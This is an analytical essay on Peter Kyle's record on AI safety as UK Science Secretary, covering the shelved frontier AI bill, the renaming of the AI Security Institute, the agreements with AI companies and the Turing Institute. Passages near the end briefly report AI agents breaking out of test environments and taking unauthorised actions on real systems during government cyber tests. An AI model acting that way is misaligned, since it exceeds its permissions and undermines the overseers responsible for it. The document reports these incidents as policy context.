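# Assessments of Peter Kyle's record on AI safety as UK Science Secretary

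## Kyle's time as Science Secretary and the general verdicts when he left

Peter Kyle, a Labour politician, was the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology from July 2024 to September 2025. He ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for UK policy on artificial intelligence (AI) until its abolition in July 2026. In 2024 Labour had promised a law to bind the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Kyle left office without introducing that bill. AI safety campaigners, technology companies, artists, researchers, MPs and journalists have all assessed his tenure, though much of what they wrote is about the government or the department and does not name him.

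### Offices and departments, 2024 to 2026

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created DSIT in 2023 as part of a plan to make the country a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. Dunlop judged in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, that its grouping of responsibilities had a clear logic but that the department struggled at first to influence other ministries. Its official purpose, as quoted in Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, was to speed up innovation, to ensure that technologies "are safely developed and deployed across the UK", and to modernise the government's own digital services. The Secretary of State was therefore responsible for research funding, telecoms, online safety and AI, and had to court AI companies while protecting the public from the risks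 of their products.

Kyle became Science Secretary when Labour formed a government in July 2024. In his first speech to Parliament in the role, he promised to champion AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech secretary pledges to ‘rewire Whitehall’ and plug the digital gap*. At his first select committee appearance, on 5 November, he told peers that the Chancellor had just raised public research spending to more than £20 billion, with a real-terms rise of 8.5% in DSIT's research budget (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

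The department grew during 2025. In January the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 steps for using AI to raise economic growth, and moved the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. In February it renamed the AI Safety Institute, DSIT's model-testing body, the AI Security Institute. On 3 June Keir Starmer, the prime minister, gave DSIT responsibility for the cyber-security of government and the public sector. Starmer (2025), in *Machinery of Government*, justified the change as a way to bring policy and technical expertise together. In July Kyle published a plan for expanding the country's computing power and wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, telling it to concentrate on defence.

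Kyle's time at DSIT ended on 5 September 2025, when Starmer reshuffled the Cabinet after Angela Rayner, the deputy prime minister, resigned over the tax on her flat in Hove. Kyle became Business Secretary, and Liz Kendall moved from the Department for Work and Pensions to replace him. Kendall announced changes to online safety rules on her first morning, according to *What next for UK tech, online safety and AI regulation* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. When she left ten months later, most of the achievements she listed also concerned online safety: standing up to Elon Musk over the chatbot Grok, banning "nudification" apps, and making the internet safer for women and girls.

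Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and sacked Kyle the same day. Kendall also left. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade*, an opinion piece written that week, describes her as sacked, while Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* (2026) reported only that she had confirmed her departure. Patrick Vallance, science minister under both Kyle and Kendall, resigned for personal reasons. Burnham then broke up DSIT. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation to the business department, and the Government Digital Service and online safety to the culture department.

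Young (2026), in *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion*, placed Kyle's dismissal among Burnham's swift moves against the ministers closest to Starmer, and The Irish Times took the same view in its headline, *Andy Burnham wastes no time in purging his government of Starmer allies* (2026). The reporting gives no support for treating the dismissal as a late verdict on his AI record. The unfinished business that worried Young was a bill on late payments to small firms.

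### The Mansion House speech

Two days before the 2025 reshuffle, Kyle set out how he understood the job in a speech at Mansion House, the Lord Mayor of London's official residence. *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025* (Kyle, 2025) opens with the premise that AI will arrive whatever any government does, and that the useful question is how far a government can shape it. His example was Zelenograd, the Soviet imitation of Silicon Valley, whose engineers copied an American microchip under orders and never caught up. He argued that a country without its own AI industry would always be "beholden to others", and he was unwilling to accept that for military technology, the health service or data protection.

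Most of what followed was a list of initiatives and investments. Kyle cited £187 million for digital and AI teaching in secondary schools, a partnership with employers to train 7.5 million workers, and a twentyfold increase in computing capacity by the end of the decade. He also described AI Growth Zones, sites meant to bring together AI companies, researchers and investors, and cited more than £44 billion of investment in British AI during Labour's first year.

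Kyle's main concern in regulation was speed. He praised Britain as a country "not burdened by over-regulation" and told regulators to "get new products to market quickly, without sacrificing safety". Two new funds came closest to addressing AI safety. One put £11 million into AI assurance, in which independent experts check that a system is secure and trustworthy. The other gave five regulators, including the Civil Aviation Authority, up to £2.7 million to help them use AI as well as regulate it. The two funds together were worth less than a tenth of the schools programme.

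Kyle mentioned neither the frontier AI bill nor the AI Security Institute. He wanted his audience's money (he closed by asking them to invest, list and scale in Britain), so he had little reason to dwell on a law that some of them might dislike. His omission of the institute is harder to explain this way, since the American AI companies respect it, according to Computer Weekly. At the least, the speech shows what he chose to put first after fourteen months in the post.

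### Verdicts from business, universities and the press

The warmest praise for Kyle came from people who were about to deal with him again. Such courtesies are normal on reshuffle day and carry little weight as assessments. Rain Newton-Smith, head of the Confederation of British Industry, the country's main business lobby, said that day that Kyle had "showed ambition to harness technology to transform our economy". In the same statement, CBI's *Welcoming Peter Kyle MP to the role of Secretary of State* (2025), she greeted him as the minister who would now handle her members' affairs and told him that he must listen to business. Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research funding, called him "a great champion for UK R&D and technology" in Times Higher Education's *Kyle promoted to business secretary as skills ‘moved out of DfE’* (2025), and also hoped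 to keep working with him.

Theo Bertram, who directs the Social Market Foundation think tank and was once an executive at TikTok, considered Kyle hard-working and decisive. The Guardian's profile, which drew on Labour sources, included the label "tech bro". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a minister can work hard and decide quickly while taking too much of his advice from one industry. In *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, given while he was in office, Kyle himself raised the charge of being "too close to big tech" and said he could think of no better place to have the argument. He had just told the audience with pride that the government had begun rolling out its GOV.UK app within a year, after he rejected a slower timetable by comparing it with Google's pace.

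University figures were less positive. In Times Higher Education's *Universities hope to feel ‘more listened to’ under Kendall* (2025), published six days after the move, Diana Beech of City St George's, University of London, complained of a "technocratic emphasis on digital transformation" and hoped Kendall would have more of the contact with universities that had been missing. John Womersley, a former head of the research council for physics and astronomy facilities, said it was clearly Vallance who made the decisions on research funding, and that Kyle seemed "very much a Labour party political actor with ambitions elsewhere". Relations had soured further days before the reshuffle, when Kyle told vice-chancellors at their annual conference, some of whom were making deep cuts, to use the "colossal resource" of their institutions to inspire change in their regions.

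These judges have interests too. Beech had advised three Conservative science ministers, and both speak from within a sector that wanted more money and attention. Their central claim still looks sound. Vallance was a former government chief scientific adviser with a seat in the Lords, and when he resigned in 2026, Times Higher Education said he was widely regarded as the driving force behind science policy for the previous two years. Delegating science to such a deputy is a defensible way to run a department, and it left Kyle more time for technology. He spent some of that time on online harms, and Womersley said he "got stuck into the online safety and digital disinformation debates". Those debates concern harm from technology, but of a different sort from the danger that frontier models might pose.

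Two harsher comments date from July 2026, after Burnham had sacked Kyle and scrapped DSIT. Computer Weekly counted Kyle among several ministers who had treated the technology brief as a "stepping stone" to a bigger job. It also described DSIT as poorly led and too close to the big American technology companies, a complaint it had made before on behalf of its natural readers, corporate technology chiefs. George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, welcomed the end of what he called "an AI deep-tech department focused on Google" in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). Freeman did not name Kyle, and he objected that AI had crowded out satellites, semiconductors and farming technology. In the same article Ben Johnson, once a special adviser to several science ministers, defended DSIT for putting the people working on AI supply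 chains, research and regulation in one department.

Hardly any of these general verdicts deal with AI safety. They are based on growth, energy, Kyle's attention to universities and the people he associated with.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute was the one research body that Kyle did not leave to Vallance. David Cameron's government had set it up in 2015 as a data science institute, and its remit grew to include AI two years later. It worked mainly on health, the environment and national security, and had lately given more attention to responsible AI and ethics. It was in trouble before Kyle intervened. According to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, a 2024 review by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, had found that the institute's governance and leadership needed to change. At the end of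 that year, 93 staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership. By April 2025 the institute planned to carry forward only 22 of its 104 projects.

Kyle's letter of July 2025 went further, asking the institute to put "defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" first, the last meaning technology that the country controls itself. He also wanted executives with the background to lead the change. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that the government would maintain its defence and security research funding for three years and place more of its own security staff inside the institute. It might also review the longer-term funding arrangement as early as the following year, although the £100 million grant of 2024 was meant to last five years. Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding altogether.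 The letter was milder, but it did make further investment depend on "delivery of the vision" he had described, and the institute could hardly ignore that condition because it relied largely on public money.

Within weeks, the institute yielded to the pressure. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, and its chair, Douglas Gurr, agreed on 15 August to "step up" defence work while keeping high-impact projects in health and the environment, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Whistleblowers had also complained to the charity regulator that the institute's leaders were misusing public funds. Innes announced her departure on 4 September, the day before Kyle left his post.

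Louis Mosley, head of Palantir's British arm, supported Kyle's plan, telling the BBC that the country was in "an AI arms race against our adversaries". Palantir supplies data software to the armed forces and had an obvious interest in more military AI. The fullest criticism appeared after Kyle had left, in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, objected to making defence almost the institute's only purpose, which he called "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was", and to using it as cover for bad management. He did not oppose defence work in itself. A staff member said that a single focus was too narrow for a technology with so many uses. DSIT replied that a body so dependent on public money should expect ministers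 to have some say. In a written answer to Parliament on 18 September, Vallance defended the letter as a way to build on the institute's strengths.

Later reviews have mostly supported Kyle's position. In 2026 a midterm review, summarised in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, found scientific excellence at the institute but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. UKRI funds the institute and answers to the government that wanted this outcome, so its agreement is weaker support than an outsider's would be. By 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) had reported a finding of "positive progress".

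Neither finding addresses Clement-Jones's argument about AI safety. He wanted the institute to give government "dispassionate advice" on ethics and regulation when he thought ministers were stalling on AI regulation. According to accounts of a staff meeting after Innes resigned, the institute's leaders said that ministers had no interest in its work on digital society and policy. If that is right, Kyle's redirection deprived the government of a source of independent advice on the rules it had promised to write.

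### Promotion or response to criticism

Times Higher Education called Kyle's move in September 2025 a promotion. Other journalists interpreted it as Starmer's response to Kyle's closeness to the technology industry.

Kyle's actions after the move fit the first reading better. By 8 September he was already in Washington to talk about technology, with a trip to Beijing planned next, and Hersey and Figueiredo advised technology companies to watch him as closely as before. The business site Not Ltd reported that Kyle told business leaders Starmer had given him licence to pursue growth in partnership with his old department. That is his own account, and ministers rarely describe a move as a rebuke, but a prime minister troubled by those ties would have had little reason to send him abroad on technology business within days.

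The public criticism of Kyle, which he acknowledged, and the turnover around him lend some support to the second reading. Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall appointed tech secretary* noted that Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, left the government in the same reshuffle and that two other DSIT posts were empty. But one was empty because Chris Bryant had followed Kyle to the business department, and Vallance stayed on with an added energy role. Rayner's resignation, which was unrelated to technology, explains the timing. The criticism could have given Starmer a motive to move Kyle, but it does not show that he acted on that motive.

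## The promised frontier AI bill that was never introduced

In its 2024 general election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Computing's *Kicking the can* pointed out that the pledge shared a sentence on page 38 with a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. Kyle repeatedly said that legislation was coming, but when he left DSIT his department had not even opened a consultation.

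### The bill's intended content

The government left the bill out of the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme, less than a fortnight after Kyle took up his post. Nover's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that Starmer had planned to include it but dropped it at the last minute without giving a reason. In the speech, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and gave no timetable. On 26 July Kyle restated the commitment and promised to "shortly launch a consultation on these legislative proposals" with industry, academics and civil society.

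Kyle had already said that Labour would write into law the voluntary codes that frontier AI companies were following, and would require the companies to release their safety data. Computing reported that ministers intended to bring a short bill to Parliament in autumn 2024. The bill would have required developers of frontier models to share them with the AI Safety Institute for testing.

Kyle gave his fullest account on 3 December 2024, when the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked him for the bill's key components. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), records two. The first was to put the existing "voluntary code" into law without altering it. DSIT later corrected this phrase to the voluntary commitments companies had made at the international AI safety summits. The second was to make the institute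 an arm's-length body with long-term objectives set in statute. He wanted no minister, "including me", to play games with it.

Kyle wanted to act because he thought AI had become too powerful to leave to promises. He did not think anyone could "go on TV and justify" doing so. But he was also keen to reassure the companies, and told them twice in the same answer that he was not disrupting their existing level of regulation.

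The bill Kyle described was modest. He mentioned no licences, fines or power to stop a release. It would mainly have stopped companies from abandoning their commitments when they became inconvenient, and protected the institute from political interference. The second aim soon looked reasonable, since the government changed the institute's name and emphasis less than three months later. Many who later criticised Kyle for failing to deliver the bill wanted a considerably stronger one.

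### The delays

The government introduced no bill in autumn 2024. In December Kyle told the committee that "the time has come" to legislate, but he gave no date. Vallance said more bluntly that there was "no bill at the moment".

Early in 2025 the government put the bill off until the summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the delay to ministers' fear of a backlash from Donald Trump's new administration, with which they wanted to align. Kyle's public warnings became stronger at about the same time. At the Munich Security Conference that February he said that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided at all costs.

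Critics noticed the delay while Kyle was still in office. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* connected it with other decisions of the same winter: the institute's new name, the scant mention of safety in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Britain's refusal, alongside the United States, to sign a pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit. Most of these were government-wide decisions. TechRepublic also gave the economic case for caution, citing a Microsoft report's estimate that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. That estimate is weak evidence about the cost of binding a handful of developers to commitments they had already made, because Microsoft sells AI and the estimate concerns slow adoption across the economy.

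In June 2025 ministers gave a new explanation for the delay, saying they wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also deal with copyright. This pushed legislation back again. The change made political sense because peers and artists had just held up a separate data bill over the use of copyrighted work in AI training. But it also tied a short and fairly uncontroversial measure to the most bitter argument in British technology policy, which suggests the government was in no hurry to regulate frontier AI.

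That summer, Vallance repeated Kyle's statement of July 2024 word for word: "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney asked in a written question when Kyle would publish the consultation. In reply, the government described its general approach but gave no date.

### Verdicts after September 2025

Olney published the most specific criticism within days of the reshuffle, in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). She wrote that "Kyle's Department" had "consistently failed to deliver", because it had introduced no bill, held no consultation and given no proper answers to written questions. As an opposition MP she had good reason to be harsh, but each item is a matter of record. She quoted Kyle's Munich warning and his promise on safety data to argue that he had understood the problem and failed to act on it. She wanted the institute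 to have regulatory powers over the most advanced systems, whereas Kyle had told MPs only that he would make it independent.

City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* is more surprising, because readers of a London business newspaper might be expected to welcome light regulation. It described "a year of drift" and contrasted Kyle's upbeat Mansion House speech with his Munich warning. It also suggested that regulatory uncertainty was one of the biggest drags on growth. On this view, businesses could lose from having no bill as well as from having one. However, the article also cited a Barclays survey in which 62 per cent of executives found the UK a more attractive base than Europe.

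The harshest criticism in the article came from Andrea Miotti, chief executive of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Miotti complained that there was "still no bill in sight" more than a year after the government took office, and that "every delay puts us all at risk". In the quoted remarks, Miotti blamed the government and did not mention Kyle. How much risk the delay added depends on what the bill would have done. Kyle's version would have left companies free to go on building more powerful systems, so Miotti's complaint is strongest as a criticism of the direction of policy.

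City AM also cited polling by YouGov. Nearly four in five Britons supported the creation of an AI regulator, and three-quarters wanted the AI Security Institute to have statutory powers. Only 9 per cent trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. The most striking figures were for particular powers:

- 96 per cent wanted audits of powerful systems;
- 95 per cent wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI;
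- 90 per cent wanted companies to need approval before training a frontier model.

City AM gives neither the poll's sponsor nor the wording of its questions, and the reported numbers are inconsistent, since more people seem to want a regulator to carry out audits than want a regulator. YouGov may have asked the detailed questions only of people who had already said they supported a regulator, in which case the share of the whole public wanting audits would be nearer three-quarters. That is still a large majority, though it was measured without any mention of what regulation might cost.

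Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* reported that Kyle had postponed the bill "ostensibly" to build a more comprehensive package, and that "some suggest" he also wanted to avoid angering the Trump administration. The article was restrained for an AI news publication whose main funder, Open Philanthropy, also pays for much of the work on AI risk. The second explanation matches what Computing had reported months earlier, but neither outlet named anyone who had heard it from Kyle, and the two may be repeating the same Westminster talk. The two motives are compatible, because a larger bill would take longer and so delay any quarrel with Washington.

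Later criticism targeted the government as a whole. In November 2025 Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) called its approach "cautious and hesitant" compared with the decisiveness of Brussels and Washington. The comparison with Washington is odd, because the Trump administration was decisive mainly in opposing regulation of American companies. In December, in a campaign that ControlAI coordinated, more than 100 parliamentarians called on Starmer and Kyle's successor, Kendall, to introduce binding rules on the most powerful systems. Support from so many parliamentarians shows that the demand had spread well beyond a few specialists.

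### The case against a bill

Defenders of the government's position have argued that Britain already has the regulators it needs. Kyle made this case in December 2024, telling MPs that AI is a general-purpose technology and that he did not want to "tumble into" a law that tried to name every possible use of it. Regulators of medicine, energy or transport know their own fields, and DSIT was paying for extra expertise where they lacked it. Gardner objected that some problems could end up being no regulator's responsibility. In health, for instance, one regulator approves a device and another inspects the hospital that uses it, but the AI in the device may keep changing after approval.

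This is a good argument against a British version of the EU's broad AI Act, which is how Kyle used it, but a poor one against the frontier AI bill, because a sector regulator such as a hospital inspector cannot test an unreleased model in California. In the same session, Kyle said that the institute would examine frontier models before they were in use and that sector regulators would take over afterwards. In December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, Business Secretary in Burnham's government, said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). He was using Kyle's reasoning to reject the kind of law that Kyle had said was needed.

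The worry that early rules become outdated quickly is a stronger objection. A bill drafted in autumn 2024 would have concentrated on tests before release. By November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was concerned about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and on companies' internal use of their models among the gaps in British safeguards, and Kyle's bill might well have missed both. Still, Parliament can amend an Act, and an independent institute with legal duties would have given it something to build on.

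Leo Ringer, an investor and former government adviser, objected more mildly. He told Transformer in 2025 that ministers needed to prevent a "mess" in which different agencies made their own decisions about AI, but that DSIT could do this by coordinating them, which was "not necessarily an argument for a bill".

The most serious objection is that a British law might lead the American companies that build most frontier models to withhold their products. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a BBC interview on 6 December 2026 in which Reynolds warned that Britain could take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He thought a legal duty to have models tested before release would be counter-productive. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems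 if a new regulator were created. According to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), Reynolds did not deny the dangers, but said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make them go away.

Nobody can test this prediction without passing the law. Britain is a valuable market, and Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in the country. Voluntary access is not secure either, since a frontier model came out in September 2026 without UK testing even though Britain had no such law. The objection is also weaker against Kyle's bill than against a new regulator with wide powers. If he was right that the bill would leave the level of regulation unchanged, it gave companies little reason to leave. They might still have disliked losing the freedom to change their minds, and an American administration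 hostile to foreign regulation might have objected on their behalf.

### Kyle's share and his successors' decisions

Kyle was in charge of the bill for fourteen months, but he did not control everything that affected it. Starmer's office decided what went into the King's Speech, and the whole Cabinet shared responsibility for relations with Trump. Kyle's failure to publish the consultation is harder to excuse. Other ministries would have had to agree to it, but it needed no parliamentary time, and he had promised it "shortly" in his first month. Even a short paper would have forced the companies and their critics to argue about actual clauses, and would have given his successor something to use.

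Kendall and Starmer, not Kyle, decided to give up on the bill. When Kyle left as Science Secretary, Transformer reported that the industry expected a consultation within weeks, but Kendall did not launch one in that time. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that in early December she all but confirmed there would be no AI bill, and credited Politico's Tom Bristow with first reporting that it had become unlikely. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no such bill. Starmer's government began work on compulsory testing but had not finished it when he lost office in July. Kyle was Business Secretary throughout these months, so he shared the Cabinet's collective responsibility for the decision.

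Burnham's government inherited no draft law but much greater pressure for one. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Kanishka Narayan, who had become AI minister when Kyle left DSIT and now attended Cabinet, was less definite about other measures. He told Byrne in a letter on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

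Narayan's public explanations varied. At Labour's conference he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who considered it an overstatement because a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. Even if Narayan had been right, the argument would not have helped much, because the models that worry MPs come from abroad. On 12 October, in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but also said that no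 country could deal with these challenges alone.

He was referring to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan said the government was considering how to use the bill against "loss of control", meaning AI systems that act outside human direction. It could, for example, have organisations report near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping ministers understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow.

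Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saw the new clause as more significant, arguing that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that reading is correct, Burnham's government could gain stronger powers through a cyber-security bill than Kyle had openly proposed. Later rules will determine how much of this power ministers can use, and Reynolds's opposition to compulsory testing suggests that they do not intend to use much.

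The business committee was dissatisfied with this approach. Its report of 18 November identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop a dangerous system and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. Two others, the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and the need for safety evidence before release, correspond closely to what Labour had intended to put into law in 2024. The committee has a Labour majority, so the report is difficult to dismiss as opposition politics.

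Burnham has focused on an international agreement. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the guardrails he wants other countries to accept during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, including openness about risks and independent expert checks on developers. He announced no frontier AI bill, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that dedicated domestic legislation would have to wait for the international effort. The journalist Shehab Khan objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "principles are not laws". Burnham's guardrails resemble the summit commitments that Kyle said in 2024 were no longer enough by themselves.

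## The AI Security Institute and the agreements with AI companies

Without a frontier AI bill, Britain's influence over the most advanced models depended on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models that companies choose to share. Kyle inherited the institute, renamed it, and made agreements with three of the companies whose models it examines.

### Testing by consent

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023. The foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". According to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), the institute was the world's first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced AI. Narayan told an audience at Imperial College that it had more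 than a hundred technical experts by October 2026.

AISI tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether a user can get round its safeguards. In November 2024, four months after Kyle took office, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of parallel tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The tests covered biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

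No company has to work with AISI. In an October 2025 answer to MPs, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kanishka Narayan said that AISI works "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" before and after release, and had tested over 30 models.

Companies gain from cooperating because they get expert testing and can tell customers about it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found vulnerabilities in their systems, according to MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the testers with challenging the company's assumptions and says that deeper access made their work more effective. Anthropic is describing its own good conduct, but it also admits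 to flaws that outsiders found.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how fully the companies cooperate. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figure of 30 models shows that AISI was active, but without a list of refusals, outsiders cannot calculate what share of important models it tested.

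### From Safety to Security

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". He listed these as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other parts of DSIT would handle.

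The institute did gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle also said the institute would test models from any country, whether or not they were openly available.

Kyle still acknowledged the more speculative dangers. In both the statement and a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

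Press coverage made the change sound larger. Slashdot's *UK Drops 'Safety' From Its AI Body, Inks Partnership With Anthropic* quoted TechCrunch as reporting a shift from existential risk and bias to cybersecurity. But Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, noted that the institute's original concerns had included chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system. Most of those are security matters.

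Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported Kyle, telling TechCrunch that the criminal misuse team and the partnership with the national security community were the next stage in tackling the same risks. As the serving chair, he had little room to disagree publicly. Criticism of the name change continued after Kyle left DSIT. In a parliamentary debate of January 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), one speaker said, without naming Kyle, that the government had "inexplicably renamed" the institute, "muddling two distinct concepts".

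AISI's later work is better evidence than either reaction. The government still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects in October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the institute's staff ran 122 cyber tests on AI agents in July 2026 and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, some of which reached real systems outside the test. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes the exchange in which Burnham read the letter out.

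AISI has continued to study loss of control, despite fears that it would stop. But Kyle openly placed bias outside the institute's work, so anyone who considers discrimination by AI systems a safety problem has a fair complaint about the new name. Kyle replied that DSIT dealt with bias elsewhere, but this answers the complaint only to the extent that those other programmes are effective.

### The agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

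Kyle's department announced its agreement with Anthropic together with the institute's new name. The agreement was a memorandum of understanding, a published statement of intended cooperation that is not legally binding. Anthropic and the government would explore how the company's Claude models could improve public services, and Anthropic would continue to work with AISI on security risks.

Two more agreements followed in July 2025. Google Cloud agreed to help train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030 and to help public bodies move off ageing computer systems. Later that month Kyle signed a memorandum with OpenAI, under which the company would consider investing in British data centres and share more technical information with AISI, while the government would look for uses of its models in fields such as education and justice. The memorandum was voluntary and left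 future purchasing decisions open.

Campaigners objected that the Google deal would make the state more dependent on an American supplier, and that the OpenAI memorandum was vague. Kyle had already defended working with the companies in February, when he told Parliament that it let the government run "scientifically informed tests" of new capabilities. This is a reasonable defence of AISI, but a weaker one of agreements that were mainly about public services, training and investment. AISI had tested a Claude model before any memorandum with Anthropic existed, so its access did not depend on one.

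The agreements also made the government both a partner of the AI companies and a tester of their models, and these roles can conflict. A company that hopes to sell to British ministries has a reason to stay on good terms with AISI, which may help the institute. But ministers who have praised a company as a partner in public services may be reluctant to publicise a bad test result or to threaten the company with legislation. There is no evidence that Kyle suppressed any result. The conflict would have mattered less if AISI had been independent of ministers, as Kyle had promised to make it.

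In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, the AI minister, replied that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Kyle had used the same argument against a general AI law. The argument did not cover models that were not yet in use.

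### Kyle's meetings with the industry

The agreements added to wider criticism that Kyle was too close to the companies. The Guardian counted 28 meetings with the technology industry in six months. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, made this criticism, and artists made a similar complaint about access during the copyright dispute. Kyle responded defiantly, saying "To this crime, I plead guilty".

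A count of this kind shows how a minister spent some of his time, but not what anyone asked for or whether he agreed. Meeting technology companies regularly is part of a technology secretary's job, and Kyle could not have arranged voluntary testing or investment without talking to them. The number would be more informative alongside a count of his meetings with safety researchers, unions and consumer groups over the same months, or with a breakdown separating frontier AI developers from firms that met him about other subjects, such as broadband. Official records of ministers' meetings also omit much informal contact, so the true figure could be higher.

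Kyle's guilty plea was a good line, but it addressed only the easier part of the criticism. Few critics thought he should refuse to meet the industry. They worried that its views would crowd out others. He could have responded by pointing to a decision the companies disliked, but without a bill, he had none to offer on frontier AI.

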